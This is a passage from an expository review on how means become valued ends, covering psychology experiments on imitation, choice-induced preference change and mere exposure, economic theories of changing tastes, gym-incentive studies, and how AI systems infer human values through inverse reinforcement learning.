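People also learn by watching others get rewards. Albert Bandura and colleagues showed children a film of someone attacking a doll. Compared with children who had seen no film, those who saw the attacker rewarded were later more aggressive towards the doll, and those who saw the attacker punished were less aggressive. Rigoli thinks these children probably learned only what attacking the doll leads to. If so, watching changed *p* in the ticket sum, *p* × *E* + *r*, but did not change the children's ends.

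Watching others can also make a neutral cue attractive. In a study by Arenson, some children performed an action, saw a visual cue and then got a reward, while others only watched. Both groups were later more likely than a control group to do something that produced the cue alone. But Arenson did not make the reward worthless before the test, so the children who had watched may have wanted the cue only because they expected a reward to follow.

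Rigoli proposes another process, imitative incentive learning, that doesn't need a reward. A person works out what someone else is pursuing and starts to want it too. The children in Bandura's experiments also copied attackers who got nothing for attacking the doll. Some psychologists explain such copying as an automatic tendency to match other people's movements, and others as a way of bonding with them. Rigoli replies that people often adapt their movements to reach the goal they think the other person had, and that they imitate even when nobody is around to bond with.

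Several experiments seem to show people adopting new ends, but each has another explanation:

- People who read about somebody trying to earn money then pursued money more themselves, but only if they already cared about money. The story may just have reminded them of an end they had.
- People who made choices on behalf of a partner, and learned after each one what the partner preferred, later chose more like the partner when choosing for themselves. The partner's approval may have rewarded them for those choices.
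- People who watched someone choose between two symbols became more likely to choose the same symbol. The symbols led to money, so they may have taken the other person's choice as a tip about which one paid better.

Rigoli's best evidence comes from a study by Greer and Singer-Dudek of children aged three to five. At first, giving the children a plastic disc for each correct answer didn't improve their performance. They then watched other children receive discs, but couldn't see what those children were doing to get them. Afterwards, giving the first group discs for correct answers on another task did improve their performance. Rigoli concludes that the disc had become an end, because the children had never seen it lead to anything else they wanted.

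That conclusion is too strong. A child who sees an adult handing out discs may assume that the discs are useful, or take one as a sign that the adult is pleased. Rigoli raises much the same objection to the experiment with symbols. A better test would be to convince the children that the discs can't be exchanged for anything, and to have a machine deliver them with no adult in the room. If the children still worked for discs, imitation would have led them to value the discs as an end, even though the discs had never been a means to anything.

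### How a culture could change its members' values

Rigoli and Lennon use these processes to explain how values differ between societies and change over time. Their main example is a serf in medieval France. When the local lord punishes him for disobedience, he learns to value obedience. Folk tales let him learn from the rewards and punishments of people he has never met, and he adopts the ends he sees others pursuing.

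A medieval serf would probably imitate other serfs rather than nobles. People tend to copy those who are skilled, of high status and similar to themselves, but medieval people believed that birth fixed a person's place in society, so nobles would have seemed too different. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that poor people today may be more willing to imitate the rich because their culture regards all citizens as equals.

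When laws, technology or the economy change, different behaviour starts to bring rewards, and conditioned reinforcement shifts people's values towards it. Imitation slows this shift, because the people around them still hold the old values. For example, if the lord lost his power to punish, the serf would no longer benefit from obeying, but his children would still see their elders obey. But this effect must depend on whom people imitate. If young serfs admired a runaway who had grown rich in a town, imitation could change their values faster than their own experience would.

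Rigoli and Lennon's list of the serf's values is hypothetical, and his obedience might have been a derived preference all along. If he obeyed only to avoid punishment, he would stop once he knew the lord was powerless, but if he had come to value obedience for itself, he would still be somewhat reluctant to disobey.

It is also unclear how learning about lights and discs extends to abstract values. Rigoli speculates that someone who has won approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to her parents might infer that she values respect for tradition. She would then pursue it in situations where no one had rewarded her. Nobody has tested this idea.

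### Carrying a caregiver's approval away from home

A child whose parents praise her for tidying her room may still keep it tidy when she lives alone. Cached values don't explain this well, because they should fade once the praise stops. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) suggest that she has learned to predict her parents' approval and now uses the prediction as a reward.

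They tested the idea in a simulation. A program moved around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles, and each step forward reduced its reward by 0.045. A simulated caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 for reaching a green square. If the square was four steps away, the net reward for the trip was 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 with the caregiver present and −0.18 without. The caregiver left after 6,000 rounds, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning program soon stopped going to the square.

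Another program had also trained a neural network to predict how much approval each action would bring. After the caregiver left, the program received the network's predictions as rewards. It kept reaching the square as often as a program whose caregiver had stayed.

The predictions also helped the program on unfamiliar grids. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it with one obstacle and then let it practise with five, where its only reward for reaching the square came from the network. It did better than a copy that had stopped learning when the caregiver left, and not significantly worse than one that still received real approval. The movements a program has learned may not suit a new grid, but the network only has to predict which actions the caregiver would approve of, and the program can learn new routes from the network's rewards.

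In another simulation, the caregiver rewarded the program when a second player reached its own goal. A boulder blocked that player's way, so the program had to move it. The program kept helping after the caregiver left, as long as it had the network.

Internalization failed when the network was trained on too little data about the caregiver. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner used a twelfth of the usual data, the program earned more and more internal reward while reaching the square less and less often. In one example, it learned to go round in loops that the network mistakenly rewarded. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also point out that a caregiver might naturally praise the program as soon as it moves the boulder. A simple learner would then conclude that moving boulders was the goal, when the caregiver valued it only as a means of helping the other player.

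The program's behavior matches the strong version of the hypothesis about people, since reaching the square was first a means to approval and then became rewarding without it. Unlike a cached value, the new reward does not fade, because the network stops learning when the caregiver leaves and later trips without approval cannot correct it. But Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built the program to work this way, so the simulation shows that such a learner could keep its values, not that children learn like this.

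A grown woman who keeps her room tidy might have internalized the value of tidiness, or she might be imagining her mother's approval, in which case tidiness is still a means. Finding out that her mother had never cared about tidiness and had praised her only to be kind should make her lose interest in tidying if she had wanted to live up to her mother's standards, but not if she had internalized the value.

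### Coming to prefer what one has chosen

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate a set of items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and rate everything again. They tended to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Researchers call this widening gap the spreading of alternatives. The usual explanation is that people feel cognitive dissonance, a discomfort about the good points of what they gave up and the bad points of what they took, and adjust their preferences to relieve it.

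Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed in 2010 that the gap between the ratings of chosen and rejected items could widen after a choice even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 for crisps and 5 for nuts, but her ratings vary a little each time, and she first rates both at 5.5. She will probably pick the crisps, because her choice also reflects her true liking. When she rates the snacks again, her ratings will on average be close to 6 and 5, so the crisps will seem to have gained a point on the nuts. If she picks the crisps 80% of the time, the chosen snack's average gain over the other is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, although she likes both snacks as much as before.

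Chen and Risen's remedy was to have some people rate the items twice before choosing. The woman's ratings would spread by the same 0.6 in this order, and her choice could not have caused it because she had not yet made it. Any extra spreading among people who made their choice between the two ratings must come from the choice. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later found that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof was wrong as stated, though part of the result could be rescued. Researchers still need the control because the artefact can arise, though not necessarily under all the conditions the proof claimed.

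The effect remains in studies that avoid the artefact. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 such studies, with 2,191 people in all, and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no sign that the result was explained by unpublished studies that failed to find the effect.

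The effect of choosing on preferences may depend on real consequences. In *Endogenous Formation of Preferences*, Voigt, Murawski and Bode (2017) gave hungry volunteers four Australian dollars and asked how much they would pay for snacks. The volunteers knew that they could buy only some of the snacks in an auction afterwards. Choosing a snack raised the amount they would pay for it, and rejecting one lowered it, but only for snacks they could buy. Voigt and colleagues caution that hypothetical bids were unreliable, which could have hidden an effect for the other snacks.

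Part of the effect may come from thinking harder about the options. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* (Lee and Pezzulo, 2026) gives the example of someone who rates a chocolate bar and an orange similarly high because both are tasty. Taste doesn't help her choose between them, so she thinks about health and picks the orange. She is still thinking about health when she rates them again, so she gives the orange a higher rating than the chocolate.

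The weak version of the hypothesis can account for this case. The woman already wanted to be healthy, and choosing reminded her that the orange was a means to health. Lee and Pezzulo call the reassessment instrumental because it helps her make the decision, but it could do that even if the orange were not a means to anything.

If deliberation is responsible, choices that require none should have little effect. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, tested such choices with lotteries for real money. One lottery, for example, offered a 32% chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50. Some people first saw each lottery beside an obviously worse one and so chose it, while others saw it beside an obviously better one and rejected it. Everyone then chose between the original lottery and a new one that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. Over eight such choices, people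 who had earlier chosen the original lotteries picked them 6.05 times on average, compared with 6.02 times for people who had rejected them. With 586 people in the analysis, the experiment should have detected even a fairly small effect.

Studies of whether blind choices change preferences have had mixed results. Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, describe an experiment in which people chose between hidden holiday destinations, which they could not have compared beforehand, and later rated them in line with their supposed choices. But *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* (2017) reports no such effect among 44 people who chose blindly between landscape pictures.

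Hornsby and Love's own experiment is harder for an instrumental account to explain. People chose between two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. The candidates then revealed their political views, and people were more likely to agree with a view, left-wing or right-wing, if their chosen candidate held it. Hornsby and Love think people adjust their preferences to fit their past choices. Agreeing with the candidate on an issue such as abortion was not a means to anything people had wanted when they chose that candidate.

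A voter might have assumed that she had good reasons for choosing a candidate, and so trusted him as a guide to politics. If so, reminding her that she chose him because of his cat should remove the effect of her choice. This explanation is less plausible for infants too young to talk, yet *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports choice-induced preferences in seven experiments with 189 of them.

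Outside the laboratory, the effect is hard to separate from habit. Hornsby and Love cite a study of 283,000 British shoppers who became more likely to buy a product again the more often they had bought it. The shoppers may have come to like the product better, or they may just have stopped looking at the alternatives. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (2025) likewise finds that repeating a choice makes people favour it later, apart from any effect of reward.

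### Liking what is familiar

Repeated contact with something can make people like it more even if they do nothing with it. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) showed 72 people made-up words that he said were Turkish. They saw and pronounced each word up to 25 times, then guessed on a scale from 0 to 6 whether it meant something bad or good. All 12 words got higher ratings from people who had seen them 5, 10 or 25 times than from people who had seen them at most twice. The result was similar for imitation Chinese characters, which people only looked at.

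These two experiments don't quite show that people liked what they had seen. Zajonc had also found that words for good things are more common than words for bad things. "Happiness", for example, appeared 761 times in a large sample of English, and "unhappiness" 49 times. So people could reasonably guess that a common Turkish adjective meant something good, even if they hadn't grown fond of it. Later researchers avoided this problem by asking people directly how much they liked the characters.

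Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, count more than 100 experiments in which people preferred what they had seen more often, but doubt that exposure alone is responsible. They compared earlier experiments that had shown certain Chinese characters nine times. People liked these characters much less when other characters in the same slideshow appeared more often:

| How often other characters appeared | Liking for characters shown nine times (−3 to 3) |
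|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.77 |
| 81 times | 0.20 |
| 243 times | −0.02 |

The figures come from different experiments, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible. But when Mrkva and Van Boven varied both kinds of exposure in one experiment, people's liking for an image depended on how often it appeared relative to the others, and the absolute number of times it appeared had no significant effect. They think that frequently shown images stand out, and that people like what stands out.

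The effect also fails to appear in some studies. Young (2022) describes work by Jason Chow and colleagues, who hoped to help older people settle into care homes by showing them pictures of staff and residents in advance. The team found no evidence that seeing faces repeatedly made older or younger people like them more. According to *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, repetition tends to lower ratings when people rate the same pictures repeatedly, and to raise them when people first look at the pictures without rating them and rate them later.

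*Headlines win elections* (2023) reports four experiments in which people read invented online newspapers to follow share prices. The headlines mentioned one politician often and another rarely, and people later tended to vote for the politician whose name they had seen more often. A voter who knows nothing else about two candidates might sensibly prefer the one who is in the news more, so their votes too could reflect an inference rather than a new liking.

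An instrumental account could treat familiarity as a sign of safety. Zajonc's *Mere Exposure* (2001) suggests that repeated exposure may be a form of classical conditioning in which the stimulus is regularly followed by the absence of anything bad. A familiar character would then be attractive for the same reason as a signal that no shock is coming. But this account has trouble explaining Mrkva and Van Boven's results, because nine harmless viewings should make a character seem equally safe whatever else is in the slideshow. It would better explain why people or animals gradually lose their fear of something strange.

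### Wants that come before learning

Most of the social processes in this section work only if the learner already wants something. Praise could not teach a child to value tidiness if she were indifferent to praise, and Rong and Kleiman-Weiner assume that approval acts as a reward for their program. Rigoli argues that people are born with social motives as well as bodily ones. In every culture studied, very young children help others without prompting, seek close bonds and try to share attention with adults. Young children also pursue novelty and surprise when these bring no other benefit, which suggests that curiosity is unlearned too.

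A motive that appears early may still be learned, because babies start learning at once. A baby might come to love her mother because her mother feeds her, which would make love an end acquired early in life. Harry Harlow's experiments with infant monkeys in the 1950s are strong evidence that feeding isn't the full explanation. The monkeys spent most of the day clinging to a cloth-covered model of a mother, even when only a bare wire model gave them milk.

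An unlearned motive can easily look like an acquired end. Allport's student, who chose a course for its convenient time, may have stayed with the subject because it satisfied an innate curiosity.

Experience can also change unlearned likes and dislikes. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that people in some places find spicy food painful, while people in others find food without spice tasteless. A girl who grows up eating chilli has usually had it in filling meals, seen her parents enjoy it, been praised for managing to eat it and tasted it almost every day. Any of these experiences could have led her to like it, but only the filling meals and the praise would make this a case of instrumental preference formation.

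## Explaining why tastes change

Someone who found opera dull at twenty may love it at forty, and researchers disagree about whether her tastes have changed. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that tastes barely change and that people only get better or worse at producing what they always wanted. The economist Ulrich Witt thinks people acquire new wants through experience, by the same kind of conditioning that makes a rat work for a light. The rational choice theorists Franz Dietrich and Christian List think a person's preferences change when different properties of the same options begin to motivate her. A growing love of music, heroin addiction and a craze for trainers are useful cases for comparing these explanations.

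### Music, heroin and fixed tastes

On Stigler and Becker's account, people don't want most of the goods they buy for their own sake. They want more basic things, such as prestige or the enjoyment of music, and they produce these from goods, time and skill. Stigler and Becker call the basic things commodities. In slightly simplified form, their model is

U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where each Z = f(x, t, S, Y)

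- U is the household's utility, and the Zs are the commodities it wants.
- x stands for goods from the market, and t for the household's own time.
- S is its skill and knowledge, and Y is anything else that helps.

Stigler and Becker think a person's utility function U stays the same for life and differs little from one person to another. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. Music appreciation can't be bought directly, but it has a "shadow price", the value of the time and goods needed to produce a little more of it.

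Someone who has heard a lot of good music gets more out of each hour of listening. Her skill has grown, so the shadow price of appreciation has fallen, and she consumes more of it. The economist Alfred Marshall described this as a taste that grows stronger with exposure, whereas Stigler and Becker attribute it to the lower shadow price.

With heroin, the commodity is euphoria, and its price rises with use rather than falling. Each use reduces the user's "euphoric capital", so the same dose produces less euphoria next time. As the price rises, he consumes less euphoria. Whether he takes more heroin depends on the elasticity of his demand for euphoria, which measures how strongly the amount he wants responds to its price.

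Suppose a listener gets 10 units of appreciation from 10 hours of music, and a user gets 10 units of euphoria from 10 doses. With experience, each hour of music yields twice as much appreciation, and each dose yields half as much euphoria, which doubles the price of a unit of euphoria. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, the user's demand for euphoria falls from 10 units to 7.1. At half a unit per dose, that takes 14.1 doses.

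| | At first | Later, elasticity 0.5 | Later, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music appreciation | 10 | 14.1 | 40 |
| Hours of listening | 10 | 7.1 | 20 |
| Euphoria | 10 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| Doses of heroin | 10 | 14.1 | 5 |

A user whose demand for euphoria is inelastic takes more and more heroin and gets less and less euphoria, although his tastes haven't changed. Stigler and Becker argue that heroin use grows because demand for euphoria was insensitive to price in the first place, which reverses the usual view that addiction makes users insensitive to price. They infer that a tax on a harmful addiction mainly takes money from addicts, while a tax on a beneficial one mainly reduces its use. In a part of their model that the table leaves out, somebody who looks ahead counts the loss of later euphoria as part of today's price, and may never start.

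Stigler and Becker set *r* at zero for every market good in the formula used for the train ticket, *p* × *E* + *r*, and hold the worth of the ends fixed. In their account, experience changes only how much of an end each good produces. They apply the weak version of the hypothesis to nearly every apparent change of taste.

Stigler and Becker explain tradition in the same way. When a country's economy changes permanently, young people usually change their behaviour more than old people do. Their explanation is that old people have skills suited to the old way of life and too few years left to make learning new ones worthwhile, not that the young are more impressionable.

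### A craze for trainers

Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, explains how the model applies to fashion. The commodity is distinction, and each new buyer of a fashionable product makes it less distinctive for everyone else who owns it. Suppose a $100 pair of trainers gives its owner 10 units of distinction while few people have them, so each unit costs her $10. Once everybody has them, they give only 2 units, at $50 each. A rival pair at the same price still gives 8 units, so she switches, although she wants distinction as much as before.

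Advertising works through beliefs. If an advert persuades her that the first pair gives 12.5 units of distinction, the price of a unit falls from $10 to $8, whether or not the advert is true. Stigler and Becker were arguing against John Kenneth Galbraith, who thought advertising creates new wants.

### Could any behaviour refute the model?

The main objection is that a model with stable preferences can be made to fit almost anything. If someone's choices change, an economist can always add an unobserved factor to the model and say that it changed too. Jacobs suggests that human capital, the S in the formula, may be the prime example of such a factor. He quotes Tyler Cowen, who saw little difference between saying that listening makes music better at producing relaxation and saying that it increases the taste for music. Joel Sobel complained that the modeller can freely choose the amount of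 human capital, the production function and even the commodities.

A mathematical result strengthens this objection. According to Jacobs, Spinnewyn showed in 1981 that the approach is equivalent to a model of rational habit formation, in which what people consumed in the past affects how much they enjoy a good now, and they take this into account when choosing. The same purchases can therefore fit either fixed tastes with changing prices or tastes that depend on experience.

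Stigler and Becker thought economists should judge the assumption of stable tastes by its usefulness, and they didn't claim to have proved it. An economist who says "her tastes changed" without saying why has explained even less than their model does. The model makes risky predictions when researchers can measure skill separately. If a woman listened to more and more opera but became no better at following it or telling one performance from another, growing skill would be a poor explanation.

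Addiction is a harder case for the model than music. Critics such as Thomas Schelling pointed out that some addicts go into hospital to stop themselves using a drug, which is odd if they are satisfying stable preferences as well as they can. Becker replied in 1992 that people may start using a drug without knowing how addicted they will become. That could explain why they regret starting, but it doesn't easily explain why they would pay to restrict their own future choices.

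### Wants acquired by association

In *The evolution of consumption and its welfare effects*, Witt (2016) allows the utility function to grow from innate needs, such as those for food, status and stimulation. If somebody repeatedly consumes a neutral good together with a rewarding one, the neutral good becomes a conditioned reinforcer, and Witt calls the result an acquired want. *Tackling Keynes' question* (Chai, 2017), a review of research in this tradition, gives the example of a person who always sleeps in a certain type of bed sheet and comes to like such sheets however tired she is.

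Witt's extended utility function has a term for each motive:

U = U[u¹(x), …, uⁿ(x), uⁿ⁺¹(x), …, uⁿ⁺ʷ(x), uⁿ⁺ʷ⁺¹(x), …, uⁿ⁺ʷ⁺ᵍ(x)]

Here x is the bundle of goods a person consumes. The first *n* terms are her innate needs, the next *w* are her acquired wants, and the last *g* are goals she has set herself through reasoning, either for their own sake or as a means to something else. When she acquires a want, the function gains a term. In Stigler and Becker's model, learning could change only the cost of satisfying wants she already had.

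On Witt's account, a man who always hears jazz at dinner with friends might come to want jazz when he is alone. The account explains less about heroin use. Acquired wants could explain why a user becomes attached to the places where he takes the drug, but Witt doesn't address why each dose has less effect on him, which is the starting point of Stigler and Becker's model.

The two accounts make different predictions about trainers. Suppose an advert shows a pair on admired athletes, and a buyer then learns that nobody she knows is impressed by the shoes. If the advert only changed her beliefs about how much distinction they would bring, she should lose interest at once, but if it gave her an acquired want, she should still find them attractive for a while.

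Witt's account of conditioning is too simple in one respect. He says wants arise when two goods are consumed together often enough, but Kamin's blocking experiments showed that pairing isn't always sufficient. If the taste of coffee already predicts everything pleasant about drinking it, a new mug should gain little value from being paired with the coffee.

### Why people keep buying more

Witt developed this theory to explain why economic growth hadn't left people in rich countries wanting nothing more. His explanation in *Learning to consume* (Witt, 2001) gave a large role to the growing variety of goods and to consumers who specialise in particular interests. His later paper adds that some needs are much easier to satisfy than others. Between 1901 and 2002, real income per person in the United States rose about sixfold, while food fell from 42.5% of household spending to 13.1%. Housing,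 which Witt links to status, rose from 23.3% to 32.8%. Spending on entertainment rose from $54 a year to $828, in 2002 dollars.

People can eat only so much, but they get used to any level of entertainment and look for something stronger. The desire for status is also hard to satisfy, because a bigger house impresses nobody once the neighbours have one too. As people satisfy old wants, they keep acquiring new ones.

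Chai's review found good evidence that demand for some goods levels off:

- In Western countries, people's consumption of sweeteners never rose above 1,000 calories a day, even as incomes grew and sugar became cheaper.
- In Russian households, average consumption levelled off at about 2,857 calories per person per day, however much income rose beyond that point.
- Americans bought about three pairs of shoes a year between 1955 and 1970. Spending took off later, when people began using shoes to signal status and bought more specialised kinds, such as athletic shoes.

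None of this shows that people acquire wants through pairing. Fixed tastes can include a limit on how much anyone wants to eat. Stigler and Becker's theory also explains the shoe boom just as well, since people may always have wanted status and found that trainers could provide it. Chai acknowledges that researchers can't directly measure which need lies behind a purchase, and says that acquired wants have so far attracted little attention.

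Experiments on advertising give the conditioning step some support. Chai cites 1987 work by Stuart and Shimp and concludes that firms have some power to create wants by associating products with things people already find rewarding, such as pictures of very attractive people. He adds that these wants can fade. None of the case studies in Chai's review includes a devaluation test, so they can't show that any product came to be valued for its own sake.

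### Is she better off with a smartphone?

If wants change, it becomes hard to say whether people are better off. Witt imagines a consumer who gets a pay rise just as smartphones appear. With her old preferences, she would have spent the extra money on a bundle of familiar goods, x. After learning to want a smartphone, she buys a bundle that includes one, x*. Her two sets of preferences rank the bundles in opposite ways:

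U_before(x*) < U_before(x), but U_after(x*) > U_after(x)

Going without the phone would be a sacrifice by her new preferences, but the phone is a waste of money by her old ones. Witt argues that utilitarian ethics gives no reason to judge by one set rather than the other, so choosing one is a value judgement. The problem recurs because the next new product will turn today's new preferences into old ones. Witt describes the pursuit of satisfaction under these conditions as a "drift".

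Stigler and Becker can avoid the problem. If the phone is just a cheaper way to produce the company and entertainment she always wanted, they can compare her old and new purchases by how much of these each provides. Witt's puzzle arises only if she has acquired a new end, which is the least tested step in his theory.

### When other properties begin to matter

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, locate the change in what a person responds to. An option has many properties, but only some of them motivate her at any time. Let M be the set of properties that motivate her now. She likes option x at least as much as option y exactly when

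{properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}

The sign ≥ stands for a person's "weighing relation", a ranking of combinations of properties that stays the same while M changes. In Dietrich and List's example, a woman chooses among four cakes, which are sweet or not and healthy or not. She ranks the combinations in this order: sweet and healthy, healthy only, sweet only, neither.

| What motivates her | How she ranks the cakes |
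|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | Sweet healthy, then plain healthy, then sweet unhealthy, then plain unhealthy |
| Sweetness only | The two sweet cakes tie for first |
| Health only | The two healthy cakes tie for first |
| Neither | All four tie |

A person motivated only by sweetness prefers a sweet, unhealthy cake to a plain, healthy one. When health begins to motivate her as well, she prefers the healthy one, even if she has learned nothing new about either cake.

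Dietrich and List show that a single weighing relation can account for all of a person's rankings if two conditions hold. First, she is indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. Second, when a new property begins to motivate her, it doesn't change how she ranks two options that both lack it. They also assume that whenever two sets of motivating properties are possible for her, so is the set of properties they share.

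*A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) presents a related model in which each motivating dimension adds its own value to an option. Its examples include a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity, and a wine drinker who begins to care about acidity and oak. The drinker may have known all along which wines were acidic but not cared.

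A defender of fixed tastes could reply that the crash taught the businessman something, perhaps how short life is, and this is hard to rule out in a single case. Dietrich and List have better evidence in preferences that switch back and forth. Information accumulates, so it shouldn't change someone's mind every time he enters a room and change it back when he leaves. They describe a recovering alcoholic who stays out of a bar because he predicts that the attractions of wine would reverse his preference against drinking, even though he would learn nothing new inside. New information also can't easily explain how someone comes to care about a possibility she had never considered, because standard theory requires her to have already given it some probability.

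The model needs extra assumptions before anyone can test it. Dietrich and List say that researchers must specify which properties could motivate a person, which situations make those properties motivate her, or how she weighs them. For example, if no more than three yes-or-no properties can motivate her at once, she can sort options into at most eight levels. Someone who strictly ranked nine options would refute that assumption.

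The model doesn't explain why a property begins to motivate anyone. It can describe a miser as someone to whom the property of being money has started to matter, but Mill's associations, Witt's conditioning or a head injury could each have made it matter. Dietrich and List also point out that the weighing relation can be read as a stable preference over options as the person perceives them. On that reading, their model is closer to Stigler and Becker's than it first appears, since this preference stays fixed while choices change.

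### Change the price, then change it back

One way to compare the explanations is to make an activity cheaper, or pay people to do it, and then remove the incentive. If people responded only to current prices, they should go back to their old behaviour. Each of the three explanations allows a preference to last longer than this, so an experimenter also has to look at what makes it disappear. Here is what they imply about a woman who keeps going to a gym after somebody stops paying her:

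| Explanation | Why she still goes | What should make her stop |
|---|---|---|
| Stigler and Becker | Skill and knowledge have made exercise easier for her | Losing the skill, or moving to an unfamiliar gym |
| Witt | The gym has become attractive through pairing with a reward | Enough visits without the reward |
| Dietrich and List | A property such as healthiness now motivates her | A setting in which that property no longer motivates her |

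The best-known experiments of this kind are in Charness and Gneezy (2009), *Incentives to Exercise*. The first involved 120 students at the University of Chicago, all of whom received a leaflet about the benefits of exercise. One group got no payment for exercising. A second got $25 for going to the gym once in a week. A third got the same $25 and then another $100 for going eight more times in the next four weeks. Swipe cards recorded their visits.

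In the seven weeks after the payments ended, students in the third group went more than twice as often as those in the unpaid group, and the difference did not shrink. Students who had been paid for a single visit behaved much like the unpaid group. The whole effect came from people who had not gone regularly before.

The extra money might have given the third group more free time, so Charness and Gneezy ran a second study at the University of California, San Diego. They recruited 168 students and excluded 12 who missed meetings. Everyone received $175 for attending three sessions where researchers took measurements such as weight and pulse. One group had no other obligation, one had to visit the gym once in a month, and one had to go eight times. The eight-visit group again went more often afterwards, and their weight, waist size and pulse improved compared with the others, so they had evidently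 not just moved their existing exercise to the gym.

The results suggest that several simple explanations are wrong. The health leaflet can't explain the difference, because every group got it. Learning where to park and how the lockers work can't explain much of it either, since one visit would teach a student most of that. If the gym had become attractive only through its association with $100, its appeal should have faded over seven weeks of unpaid visits. But the students may have become fitter and started to feel better after exercise. That reward would have continued, so they could have kept going to feel well, without wanting exercise for itself.

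Payment also didn't put the students off exercise, whereas a reward had put Lepper's nursery-school children off drawing. The children had already liked to draw, but the students who responded to payment had seldom gone to the gym and probably had little enjoyment to lose.

Later results have been less encouraging. Chapman and Gneezy (2024) say in *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)* that the effects of incentives often don't last long after the incentives end. Quartz's *The surefire way to motivate yourself to go to the gym* describes a trial with 836 new gym members. Some were offered a $30 or $60 gift card for going nine times in six weeks, and others got a $30 card however often they went. The average member went twice in the first week and once a week after eight weeks. The groups with an incentive did slightly better, but the difference was not significant.

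This trial is a weak test of whether exercise changes tastes, because the payments hardly changed how much people exercised. Nine visits in six weeks was probably close to what the average new member would have made without payment. By contrast, Charness and Gneezy's successful groups went from rarely exercising to exercising about twice a week.

### Discovery, acquired taste and habit

Even when people do keep going, they may have changed in different ways. Chapman and Gneezy distinguish preference discovery, acquired taste and habit formation.

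In preference discovery, a person tries something new and finds that she likes it. Someone who dislikes the idea of raw fish may love her first bite of sushi. Chapman and Gneezy therefore suggest paying people to try ten kinds of exercise instead of paying them to repeat one. For most activities a single try should be enough, so discovery is a poor explanation of the Chicago results, where one paid visit had almost no effect. Chapman and Gneezy make an exception for activities like skiing, which are frightening until a person becomes good at them. Exercise might be similar. But as Jacobs says of a related theory, no result can refute the idea unless somebody specifies how much experience a person needs to discover her preferences.

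An acquired taste is a liking that develops through repetition, often for something unpleasant at first. Coffee is bitter, but a regular drinker may get used to the bitterness, come to like the taste because it is familiar, or associate it with caffeine's effects. Only the association with caffeine would make the liking a case of a means becoming an end.

Habit can keep a behaviour going without any new liking, as it did for rats that had pressed a lever hundreds of times. Economists use "habit" more broadly than psychologists do, to cover any case in which doing something now makes it easier or more rewarding later. A gym-goer who has learned when the pool is quiet has a habit in the economists' sense, even if she thinks carefully about every visit.

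Chapman and Gneezy also warn against confusing an acquired taste with learning that an unpleasant activity pays off. Most people who wear seat belts do so for safety and don't enjoy wearing them. To tell the two apart, Chapman and Gneezy imagine a magic button that delivers the outcome without the activity. If someone who exercises for her health would press the button, they conclude that she hasn't acquired a taste for exercise.

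That conclusion is too quick, because even a keen runner would be foolish to turn down guaranteed health. What she does after pressing the button would be more informative. If she still runs once her health is guaranteed, something other than health must attract her, perhaps the running itself or the friends she runs with.

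## Telling means from ends by observed choices

A woman who runs every morning looks the same whether she loves running or only wants to be healthy. To find out, we have to change something about her situation, as the magic button would. Programs that infer what people want from their behavior face the same problem, as do researchers trying to find out what a program has learned to pursue.

### What one choice leaves open

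In the example from Marklund and colleagues, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, and her AI assistant has to guess whether she likes the taste or wants to be healthy. Suppose that vegetables raise her chance of good health by 0.5, that ice cream doesn't affect it, and that the taste of ice cream is worth 3 to her. Three quite different women could then have the same preference:

| | Taste of vegetables | Worth of good health | Total for vegetables | Total for ice cream |
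|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eats for health | 0 | 10 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 3 |
| Likes the taste | 5 | 0 | 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 3 |
| Both | 2 | 6 | 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5 | 3 |

All three choose vegetables and want them equally strongly. The assistant would learn no more from a hundred lunches with the same menu than from one.

A choice can also rest on a mistake. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. If we already know that he hates anchovies, the second explanation is more likely. Some programs reason similarly. They start with a probability for each combination of wants and beliefs, then favour the combinations that best explain what the person did. The assistant could likewise assume that Alice, like most people, prefers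 the taste of ice cream. But that assumption is based on other people, and Alice may be unusual.

### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method of searching for a reward function that would make a given behaviour sensible. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for the behaviour that earns the most under a given reward function.

Any set of observed choices fits many reward functions. A function that gives 0 to everything always fits, because it makes no choice worse than another. The shaping theorem shows that adding a shaping bonus to a reward function never changes the best policy, so if one function fits, infinitely many others do too.

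Some of this ambiguity is harmless. An assistant that wrongly included a shaping bonus in Alice's reward function could still serve her well. But confusing taste with health leads to bad decisions as soon as her options change.

Marklund and colleagues showed that a program that learns from people's choices can easily mistake value for reward. In one common method, people compare short clips of behaviour, and the program treats the clip they choose as the one with more reward. But people may also consider what they expect to happen after the clip ends.

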